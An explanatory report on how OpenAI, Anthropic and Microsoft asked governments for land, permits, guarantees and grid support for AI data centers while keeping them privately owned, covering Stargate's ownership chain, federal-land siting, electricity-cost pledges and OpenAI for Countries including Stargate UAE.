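# How frontier AI companies prefer public–private partnership over public ownership of compute

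## Kinds of government support for AI data centers, and OpenAI's plans of January 2025

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models. They need compute, meaning AI chips and the data centers that house and power them. Since January 2025 these companies have asked governments to help them get more compute through faster permits, land, power lines, tax credits and promises to buy. They have mostly not asked governments to own the machines. The arrangement they favor is usually called a public–private partnership, in which a government supplies land, permits, money or demand, and a company builds, runs and usually owns the facility. Under public ownership of compute, a government would own the machines and decide who uses them.

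Company documents seldom argue against public ownership. Most take private ownership for granted, so readers have to infer the companies' preference from what they request and what they leave out.

### Why power and capital set the limit

A frontier data center consists of large halls full of AI chips, the network that links the chips, a cooling plant, a substation and backup power. Builders state its size in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. One gigawatt can supply 750,000 to 1 million homes, according to the property-data firm CoStar. The same site often has two published figures, because some people count only the computing equipment (IT power) and others add cooling and overhead (facility power). Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites by satellite. Epoch AI counts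 20.4 GW of facility power across 99 AI data centers, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

Power on that scale comes slowly. Epoch AI found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. A large customer also needs interconnection (a utility's approval and a physical link to the grid), and the queues are long. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, reported that the operator of most of the Texas grid faced roughly 474 GW of connection requests in August 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. Some builders now skip the queue by building gas plants on site, which costs more.

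Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives a projected capital cost of $53 billion for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Buildings account for the smaller part of this cost, and chips presumably for most of the rest. Anyone who wants several gigawatts has to borrow, and lenders want to know who will pay if demand for AI falls short.

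### Seven forms of support

A government's role in easing either limit can range from very small to nearly total, and the forms of support below are listed roughly in that order. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its spending from its tax bill. A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. It is one kind of "credit enhancement", the industry term for anything that makes a debt safer to hold. A purchase commitment, or offtake, is a promise to buy a facility's output for years ahead. It helps the builder borrow because lenders can count on the revenue. An equity stake means shares in a company.

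| Form of support | Who owns the machines | Who bears the loss | Who takes the profit | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Company | Company and its lenders; neighbors, if a hurried review misses some harm | Company | Company |
| Lease of public land | Company (the government keeps the ground) | Company and its lenders; the government may get an empty site back | Company, less the rent | Company, within the lease |
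| Tax credit | Company | Company and its lenders; the treasury forgoes revenue | Company | Company |
| Loan guarantee | Company | Shareholders first, then taxpayers up to the guaranteed sum | Company; the government gets a fee if it charges one | Company |
| Purchase commitment | Company | Government, if the output proves worth less than the agreed price | Company | Government for the share it buys, company for the rest |
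| Equity stake | Company | All shareholders, the government included | All shareholders, in proportion | Company, unless the government's votes or contract say otherwise |
| Public ownership | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government |

The public takes on losses several rows before it gains a share of the profits or control. Under a loan guarantee, taxpayers cover lenders' losses if the company defaults, but the company keeps the profits and decides how the machines are used. The rows are only roughly in order of how much public money is at risk, since a guarantee on $100 billion of debt exposes the public to far larger losses than a 1% shareholding would.

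An example with invented numbers shows why a company would want a government guarantee. Suppose it borrows $8 billion to build a data center. Lenders who fear a default charge 8% interest, or $640 million a year. If the government guarantees the debt, the lenders have little reason to care whether the data center succeeds, and they accept 5%, or $400 million. The company saves $240 million a year, and the government spends nothing at first, but taxpayers now bear the default risk. If the company fails with the whole debt outstanding, and the site and chips sell for $3 billion, the government owes the lenders the remaining $5 billion. If the company succeeds, the government receives only its ordinary taxes. The government could charge for the risk, and a 1% annual fee would recover $80 million of the company's yearly saving. Whether that is enough depends on the odds of failure and the price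 of used AI chips in a slump, and both are hard to estimate.

### The Economic Blueprint

By the start of 2025, OpenAI was asking for several of these forms of support at once. On 13 January, a week before Donald Trump took office, OpenAI (2025) announced its Economic Blueprint. The document, OpenAI's *AI in America*, opens with a foreword by Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, who compares AI with the car. Europeans invented the car, Lehane writes, but Americans mass-produced it, with the help of officials who built the roads. In this comparison, government provides the infrastructure that private companies need to develop the industry.

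Data Center Dynamics reported that Lehane had presented much of the list at a Washington think tank while Trump was president-elect. The list takes up a chapter of the Blueprint called "Infrastructure as Destiny".

The mildest request is for AI Economic Zones, which local, state and federal governments would create with industry. Builders of solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors would get permits much faster in these zones. In Lehane's earlier version, a share of the compute in each zone would go to local startups and businesses. The Blueprint goes further and proposes, separately from the zones, that governments require AI companies to provide "meaningful amounts of compute" to public universities. Kansas, for instance, might set up a hub for AI in agriculture.

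This may not be a good bargain for the places that host the data centers. According to Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, OpenAI would gain quick approvals and financial incentives, and universities would gain computing that they can hardly afford otherwise. Local governments would get tax revenue, but also a strained grid and the risks of a hurried review. The size of the compute donation was still undecided. Goetzel also cites US Chamber of Commerce figures from 2017, in which a typical large data center supports 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 afterwards. Those figures predate the AI boom, but the number of jobs probably still falls steeply once construction ends.

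OpenAI also wanted "dramatically increased" federal spending on power and data transmission, quicker approval of new lines, and a National AI Infrastructure Highway to join up the regional grids. This is money for things around the data center, and other customers would use the lines too. OpenAI did not say who would own them. (By November 2026 the company was pledging to pay in full for its own electricity and grid upgrades, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.)

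To show urgency, OpenAI wrote that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not attract it. OpenAI cites no outside source for the figure and does not explain why money that isn't invested in American projects would go to Chinese ones rather than to European projects or bonds.

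The claim that $175 billion is waiting to be invested also seems to conflict with the chapter's most ambitious request, for "federal backstops for high-value AI public works". OpenAI justifies that request by arguing that private markets alone may not be enough to pay for the infrastructure AI needs. The two statements are consistent only if the infrastructure costs far more than $175 billion, and the plan that OpenAI announced eight days later suggests the company thought it did.

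"Backstop" is a loose word for government support that limits private losses, and OpenAI got into a public dispute over it in November 2025. In the Blueprint, the company names purchase commitments and credit enhancements. Both belong in the middle of the table, where the public takes on risk and the company keeps the machines. In return, industry and users would follow the government's rules. OpenAI adds that the resulting infrastructure "would be considered strategic national assets", but it does not propose that the public own it, share in the profits, or have a say over its use. Its one example of such an asset is new energy sources for data centers, so it is unclear whether the data centers themselves would count. The earlier proposal was narrower and clearer. The government would commit to buying energy so that private investors would fund expensive power projects.

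Two items in the chapter point toward public compute. First, OpenAI supports funding a National AI Research Resource, a pool of compute and data for scientists, innovators and educators. It would use public money for public research and supplement the companies' own data centers. Second, the university requirement would let the companies keep ownership of their machines but require them by law to give up some computing time. This is the only place in the chapter where OpenAI offers the public a say in how private compute is used. Anthropic and Microsoft also sent the government their own requests during 2025.

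### Stargate and its owners

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump announced a $500 billion project called Stargate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle stood beside him in the White House (Fortune, 2025). The setting misled even the law firm that advised on financing for the first site. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) described Stargate as a "federal government initiative".

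Stargate was a private company, at least on paper. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), it intended to invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI, starting "immediately" with $100 billion. SoftBank had financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, which Verdict describes as Abu Dhabi's AI investment vehicle. A foreign government's fund, but not the US government, was therefore among the founding shareholders of a project that OpenAI presented as protecting American national security.

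Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* that Altman told colleagues the two companies would commit $19 billion each. Together that is less than 8% of the $500 billion. The rest would have to come from other investors and mainly from lenders.

OpenAI's announcement includes no federal money, guarantee or land. President Trump launched the project and, in answer to a reporter, said he would like to see federal land opened to data centers, according to Fierce Sensors. That is a promise of the kinds of support in the top two rows of the table.

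The first site, at Abilene in West Texas, was older than Stargate. Work on its first two buildings began in June 2024, and by January 2025 the main contracts were in place. Nearly every part of it has a different owner:

- The buildings belong to a joint venture of the asset manager Blue Owl, the developer Crusoe and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure. They stand on the Lancium Clean Campus, as noted in Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*.
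- JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first phase and led a group that lent $7.1 billion for the second, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. That makes $9.4 billion of debt in a $15 billion development.
- Oracle leases the whole campus for 15 years, owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI, an arrangement that the writer M.G. Siegler quotes from the news site The Information.
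- OpenAI owns neither buildings nor chips. It decides what they compute.

The single "company" in the table therefore consists of at least five companies and a group of banks. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and would be left with the chips. If Oracle stopped paying too, the loss would fall on the joint venture and then on its lenders, so private parties carry the risk at every stage. MGX is not among the named owners of the Abilene buildings, so its place in the Stargate company may have given Abu Dhabi little claim on the site that is in operation.

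More than a year after its launch, the Stargate company had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays The Information's reporting. The partners had argued for months over who would control the sites. By April 2026 OpenAI had in practice given up the joint venture for separate leasing deals, and it called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Lenders' caution was part of the reason, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. This is some evidence for the Blueprint's worry about private markets, though the lenders balked at OpenAI building for itself and kept lending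 to firms that build for OpenAI.

"Stargate" now covers most data centers that others build for OpenAI, including projects abroad under the name OpenAI for Countries.

### How much of it exists

The January announcement included no figure for power. Six months later, OpenAI described its White House commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW in the United States over four years, in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). By September 2025 it had plans for nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, including an Oracle deal worth over $300 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI has since added more than 1 GW in Michigan, 3.2 GW in Georgia and about 8 GW in Ohio. The planned total is roughly 19 GW, nearly double the 10 GW target, though the sum mixes IT power with other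 measures.

Far less capacity is running than was planned. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites with over 9 GW planned by 2029. Oracle was to own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at two. Only Abilene was operating, at an estimated 0.6 GW. Within days, Epoch AI halved that estimate to about 0.3 GW, after a post by Oracle implied that less was working, and moved the date for reaching 0.6 GW to late May, according to its *Changelog*. Even that date may have been too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025), a directory entry that the group keeps updating, estimates 412 MW of IT power at a cost of $15.6 billion, about 3% of the planned $500 billion. It lists the last four buildings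 as roofed but not confirmed to be running. If all eight buildings were working by the end of 2026, Abilene would supply 1.2 GW, or 12% of the 10 GW originally planned.

The other campuses are still being built. Shackelford County had nothing online in July 2026, and neither did Milam County, Texas, where SoftBank owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that on 19 November Texas permitted a gas plant in Shackelford County with 620 engines and about 2.6 GW of capacity, replacing an earlier permit that covered less than half of the power the campus needs. The state had paused such permits for two months, and its governor-elect had campaigned on pausing them again.

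Some of the delay is surely due to OpenAI and its partners rather than government. Amazon began building a data center for Anthropic in Indiana at around the same time as work began at Abilene. The Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times Stargate's capacity by Cleanview's count. The comparison is rough because Indiana and Texas have different grids.

The Ohio project is the one to which the federal government has made a concrete contribution. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a public–private partnership at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, one of 16 federal sites it had chosen for data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The campus is partly on that federal land and partly on private land. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease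 it for 20 years and pay only as capacity is ready, under terms OpenAI (2026) published in August. SB Energy also plans a power plant with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding, as Oladimeji (2026) wrote in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*.

The chipmaker Nvidia provides the guarantee in this deal, through credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant is found, and to cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This works like a state loan guarantee, except that Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk instead of taxpayers. Nvidia gets more for its risk than the government in the invented example did, because the campus will hold only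 Nvidia hardware and the company is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. The deal shows that a private firm will sometimes guarantee a data center of this size, at least when it sells the chips used there.

The first 800 MW in Ohio should be ready in 2028, largely using existing power lines. Any further capacity depends on new gas plants, new transmission lines, permits and environmental reviews.

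## Land, permits and power: the requests of 2025 and the promises that followed

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint listed what the company wanted from government but gave little detail on how to deliver it. Anthropic worked out which laws the government could use.

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. Much of its ten-page answer dealt with security, chip exports and testing models for dangers. On energy, it proposed a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by 2027. Running around the clock, this would supply about a tenth of the electricity the United States uses. Anthropic wanted faster permits and power lines, and federal property where companies could put power plants and data centers side by side. It also wanted Washington to work with states and towns to ease their permit rules.

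One request in Anthropic's submission comes close to public compute. The company asked the government to build classified and unclassified computing systems so that it could test AI companies' powerful models. The companies would still train their models on private machines.

### Anthropic's case for 50 gigawatts

Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) explained the reasoning at length and softened the target. The United States would need a total of at least 50 GW for AI by 2028, rather than 50 GW of new power.

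The estimate starts with training, the process of producing a model. Anthropic expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of American companies would each want a 5 GW site, so frontier training would take 20 to 25 GW. Many forecasters expected that running the finished models for customers would take at least as much again, for a total of about 50 GW.

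Anthropic reached a similar figure from outside forecasts. The research organization RAND had projected that AI could need 117 GW worldwide by 2028, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power. The calculation assumes that the United States keeps its share, which is what Anthropic wanted policy to achieve, so the 50 GW is partly a goal. Such forecasts are also unstable, as a leading one from 2023 had put AI's worldwide need in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW.

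Anthropic argued that the United States was falling behind, writing that China had brought over 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Anthropic's source is an analysis of China's record year for solar and wind, and a gigawatt of solar capacity produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas capacity. Both figures also include all new power plants, regardless of what they supply. Anthropic attributed China's speed partly to officials skirting environmental reviews, a practice it did not recommend copying.

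The target date has since slipped. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Covering electricity price increases* that the sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". The sites Epoch AI tracks have less than half that capacity.

### How the federal route would work

Anthropic expected a frontier data center to take up to two years to build, so a site that was to run in 2028 needed its approvals in 2026. The ordinary route was too slow for that. The data center, its power plants and its power lines each need land-use and environmental permits, which can come from federal, state and local authorities. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and utilities typically take four to six years to connect a new power plant. Anthropic proposed a different route:

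1. **Land.** The Defense Department or the Energy Department picks sites, mainly in the West, and leases them to private developers through a competition. Because the ground is federal, the developer does not need state or local zoning approval. Power plants go on nearby land that the Bureau of Land Management, another federal agency, can lease out.
2. **Environmental review.** A federal lease brings in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the effects of their actions. A NEPA review can take years too, but the federal government controls its pace. Agencies would study the general effects of data centers before choosing any site, reuse old studies, and exempt some kinds of equipment. One study they could reuse is the Navy's 2024 review of a data center project at an air station in California.
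3. **Power lines.** A line that crosses only federal land needs no state or local transmission approval. For other lines, the Energy Department would become the developer's partner under Section 1222 of a 2005 energy law. The department has argued that state regulators have no jurisdiction over such a project, because Congress never waived the department's immunity from them. Anthropic had in mind lines of a few dozen miles, paid for by developers.
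4. **Interconnection.** Utilities cut the wait to two or three years. They might auction places in the queue, for example, or give priority to customers who agree to use less power on peak days. If that fails, and only as a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put work for national defense ahead of other orders.

Anthropic's targets were for the government to choose sites and developers by December 2025 and finish the reviews by June 2026, and for the data centers to be complete by early 2028. It thought the executive branch could do this without new powers from Congress.

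Under Anthropic's plan, the federal government would be the landlord, the main regulator and a lender, though it would lend mostly to other industries. It would guarantee loans to companies that make transformers and circuit breakers, which hesitate to expand because AI's demand for power might fall. It would also promise to buy this equipment whenever prices fell below a set level. For transmission lines, the Energy Department would draw on credit lines of $3.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and might sell the resulting loans to investors so that it could lend again. Taxpayers would not be guaranteeing any data centers, but they could still lose money on transformers and power lines if demand for AI collapsed.

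Anthropic assumes throughout that "developers" will build and hold the data centers. It does not consider government-owned data centers or suggest that the public should get computing time in return for the land, as OpenAI had proposed for universities. It also does not discuss what rent a developer should pay.

### Microsoft's shorter list

Microsoft had more money of its own and asked for less. On 3 January 2025, ten days before OpenAI's Blueprint, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an essay with suggestions for the incoming administration and Congress, as Fox Business reported in *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy*. Smith wrote that Microsoft would invest about $80 billion in AI data centers that fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States, according to TelecomTalk's *Microsoft President Welcomes The Golden Opportunity for American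 AI* (2025). The essay also called for training in AI skills.

The requests became more specific in May. In *Winning the AI Race*, written testimony to a Senate committee, Smith (2025) asked for reliable timelines for federal permit decisions, a lead agency to guide each application, and federal support for expanding the grid. Smith said the biggest problem might be a shortage of skilled workers, since the country would need to recruit and train half a million electricians over ten years, and therefore asked for federal training funds and tax incentives. Smith also asked for more money for university research and wider access to the government's data and computing.

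Smith was more explicit than Anthropic about who should build. Smith told the senators that the country would need to "support the private sector at every layer" of AI, from data centers to applications. The publicly funded computing in the testimony would serve research, much like the National AI Research Resource that OpenAI supports.

The two companies disagreed about what was delaying construction. Anthropic called state and local zoning, which can take years, especially onerous. Smith told the senators that the number one permitting problem for new electricity infrastructure was a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. That permit could take up to two years, while state and local ones took less than one, according to S&P Global's *AI sector frets that environmental permitting hinders power generation growth* (2025).

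Smith was speaking from experience, since Microsoft had 872 applications pending in more than 40 countries. Anthropic was planning for sites several times larger than any then running, which may well meet more local resistance. But if Smith is right, moving to federal land removes only the smaller obstacle, because the wetlands permit applies there too. Anthropic advised choosing sites away from wetlands and asked the Army Corps for a single nationwide permit for data centers.

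They also differed over who should decide. Smith wanted federal agencies to do their existing job faster, while Anthropic wanted to move decisions from states and towns to the federal government.

### What Washington granted

The White House took up much of this in the same month as Anthropic's report. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended changes to environmental review and permitting so that companies could build data centers and their power supply quickly, according to Morgan Lewis' *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its March submission, in a statement the White House reprinted in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Other companies had asked for similar things, so it is hard to tell how much influence Anthropic had.

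On the same day, President Trump signed an order on permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. He told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer suitable land. The Commerce Department was to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments. Agencies were to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require an environmental review under NEPA, so a company could receive substantial public money without the review that usually comes with federal involvement.

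The administration had begun work on using federal land for AI infrastructure before Anthropic's report appeared. The trade association INCOMPAS (2025) filed comments in May, after the Energy Department asked for views on putting such infrastructure on its property. In July the department named the first four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Work on power lines and grid connections followed. In an October letter, OpenAI (2025) welcomed an Energy Department move to streamline "state-by-state processes" that had delayed energy projects, and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year.

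The Ohio campus, partly on federal land, follows Anthropic's model closely but is behind Anthropic's timetable. In August 2026, the project still depended, as OpenAI acknowledged, on reviews that were supposed to be finished two months earlier. The capacity due in 2028 is less than a fifth of the 5 GW that Anthropic expected one training run to need that year.

Companies building on federal land still have to bargain with local communities. OpenAI has promised $40 million for local priorities in Pike County, on top of $40 million from SB Energy, which is also to pay for all the grid upgrades and new lines. OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 jobs during construction and 2,500 long-term jobs afterward.

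### Who pays for the grid

Faster permits do little for people who think a data center will raise their electricity bills. Anthropic accepts that data centers can raise bills in two ways. The utility builds lines and substations for the new customer and may spread the cost over everyone's bills. The new demand also tightens the market, so everyone pays more for power.

The size of the effect is disputed. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. That is the extreme case, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill. Microsoft attributes recent increases partly to inflation, supply shortages and overdue grid repairs, and those factors surely caused some of the rise near data centers.

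Opponents also object to the way companies win local approval. In Hobart, Indiana, the city council approved a tax abatement for an Amazon data center, and Amazon agreed to pay the city $10 million for two building permits and $175 million more over three years, according to the news site TribLive. Opponents said the money unduly influenced officials. Microsoft has also had trouble expanding near Lake Michigan.

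President Trump had given the companies much of what they wanted on permits, but in January 2026 he wrote that they must "pay their own way", according to Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers*. In February the White House was discussing a draft agreement under which companies would cover their grid costs and sign long-term power contracts, according to E&E News' *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*.

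Microsoft responded first, with *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, published on 13 January 2026. The company wrote that asking the public to pay for AI's added electricity costs was "both unfair and politically unrealistic". This is hard to reconcile with Smith's request for federal support for the grid eight months earlier, unless that support was meant for the parts of the grid that everyone uses.

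Microsoft promised to ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. In Wisconsin it backs a special rate for "Very Large Customers". Once a state commission approves such a rate, the utility must charge it and Microsoft must pay it, even if the company later changes its mind about the promise. Where no such rate applies, residents have only the promise, which covers only data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals. The campaign group Food & Water Watch replied the same day, in *Microsoft’s “Community-First AI” Plan is Corporate Greenwashing, Nothing More* (2026), that the industry would never regulate itself for anyone else's benefit.

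Anthropic went further in February, pledging to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, to bring new power plants online to match its demand, and until then to cover any price increases its demand causes. Anyone can check the first pledge against a utility's accounts. The pledge on prices depends on an estimate of what electricity would have cost without the data center. Anthropic says it will make this estimate with utilities and outside experts, but it gives no method and does not explain how the money would reach customers. A Fast Company headline listed by Global Energy Monitor's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan short on details.

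Anthropic will pay for the upgrades through its monthly electricity charges, so the utility may not recover the full cost if Anthropic stops being a customer. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines for a data center and plans to recover $40 million a year for 15 years. If the company leaves after five years, the utility still has $400 million to recover, and other customers may have to pay it. A contract with a minimum term or an exit fee would prevent this, but the pledge includes neither. The pledge also doesn't cover computing that Anthropic rents in existing data centers, where the company is only "exploring" what to do.

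In January 2026, OpenAI promised that its Stargate sites would not raise energy prices for nearby residents (Semafor, *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices*, 2026). On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and in all but one they backed restrictions or rejected proposals that favored development (Sataua, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, 2026). Such local restrictions would probably have little force over data centers on federal land, which is part of why Anthropic's 2025 plan appeals to builders and alarms opponents.

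OpenAI published its National Community Compact two days after the vote. The company told Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, that it had already been working on the pledges. They include financial assurances that protect other customers if OpenAI delays, shrinks or cancels a project, which fills the gap in the example above. OpenAI will also publish construction plans, commission independent noise studies, and report its water and electricity use. It will not make officials sign nondisclosure agreements before talks, though it keeps narrow protections for security and trade secrets. Under a separate program announced that week, when the grid is under strain, OpenAI will cut power use at campuses it develops directly (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*).

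The compact applies to future American campuses that OpenAI owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). There may be few of these, since OpenAI leases most of its data centers from other companies. OpenAI has made separate promises for the Ohio campus and says it will turn them into a local compact with specific public measures.

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Sataua that residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that raises their energy costs. Unless OpenAI writes its pledges into contracts with utilities or local governments, they do not bind it as an approved rate binds Microsoft in Wisconsin.

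OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make some of these promises compulsory. In a policy blueprint released with the compact, it calls for laws that would require data center developers to pay their electricity costs and would limit their use of nondisclosure agreements, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026). It also wants incentives for AI companies that use less power at peak times. The laws on developers would apply to companies that build for OpenAI, whom the compact does not cover.

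## OpenAI for Countries: data centers offered to foreign governments

OpenAI's compact and its Blueprint concern sites in the United States. OpenAI offers governments elsewhere data centers of their own and asks them for money as well as land and power. OpenAI (2025) announced this program, OpenAI for Countries, on 7 May 2025, writing that many countries had asked for help building something like Stargate.

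### The terms of May 2025

OpenAI offered each partner country roughly the following:

- OpenAI helps to build data centers inside the country. The country helps to pay for them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).
- Citizens get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services.
- OpenAI keeps improving the security of its models, including the physical security of the data centers that run them.
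- OpenAI and local investors set up a fund for the country's start-ups.
- The country invests in the global Stargate project.
- OpenAI coordinates the arrangement with the US government, which can use export controls to decide where American AI technology goes.

OpenAI's first goal was ten projects with countries or regions. Lehane told Axios that the deals would differ, and some countries may want only part of the package. Estonia, for instance, is testing a ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum, according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026).

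OpenAI did not say who would own the data centers. In a security paper released ten days later, it did write that partner countries would commit money to expanding Stargate in the United States. One of the paper's three principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner would therefore help pay for a data center in its own country and for more advanced ones in the United States.

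That investment might pay off, since investors in Stargate presumably get a share of the profits, unlike American taxpayers under the Blueprint. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025), OpenAI suggested a similar arrangement for American towns that host Stargate sites. Local "AI trusts" would receive part of a project's gains, much as a state fund in Alaska shares oil revenue with residents. OpenAI called the document's ideas "food for thought".

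### What "sovereignty" covers

OpenAI says the program gives countries "sovereign" AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that governments seeking technological sovereignty want secure infrastructure, less reliance on foreign technology and control over sensitive data. OpenAI's offer mainly addresses control over data, which stays on servers inside the country, where local law applies to it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) gives public services, finance and national security as examples of uses "where jurisdiction matters". A hospital that cannot legally send patient records abroad could use a model running on a local server.

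American law may still apply to data stored in these foreign data centers. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or subpoena can make an American technology company hand over data it stores abroad. Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University, wrote in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* that it was unclear how OpenAI could promise sovereignty while this law was in force. The law applies to the company wherever its servers are, so storing data locally probably gives little protection if OpenAI can read the data.

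A country could also own every chip in a data center without controlling the models that run on them. In its security paper, OpenAI wrote that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval. It would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it and might find some too dangerous for certain sites, so the host country could not insist on getting the newest one.

### Stargate UAE

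The United Arab Emirates was the first country to sign. On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. About a week later OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it would have a 1 GW cluster there, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The cluster costs about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

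The Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus, and several American companies help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI's other partners in the cluster are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's announcement does not cover who will own the chips, how the partners will split the profits, or what happens if a tenant leaves early. G42 presumably owns the buildings and bears the loss if they stand empty.

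The Emirati state has strong influence over G42. The Straits Times noted that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) describes the firms building the campus as state-backed. Abu Dhabi also has a stake in Stargate's American company through MGX. Even if the state is not the campus's formal owner, the arrangement is much closer to public ownership than anything OpenAI has built in the United States.

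The US government has some control through export rules. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia's chips. The UAE also promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the technology, and the two governments are to tighten checks on who uses the machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the campus's compute as reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Export licenses for the chips can add to these published terms.

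A company under a senior Emirati official builds the data center, and mainly American companies decide what it computes. The Emiratis mostly get services. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Larry Ellison of Oracle said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

The site has also turned out to be in a war zone. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that by September Emirati officials were planning to spread most of the 5 GW around the country, put some of it underground and add air defenses. If the state pays for the air defenses, it will be providing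 a kind of public support that no American data center has needed.

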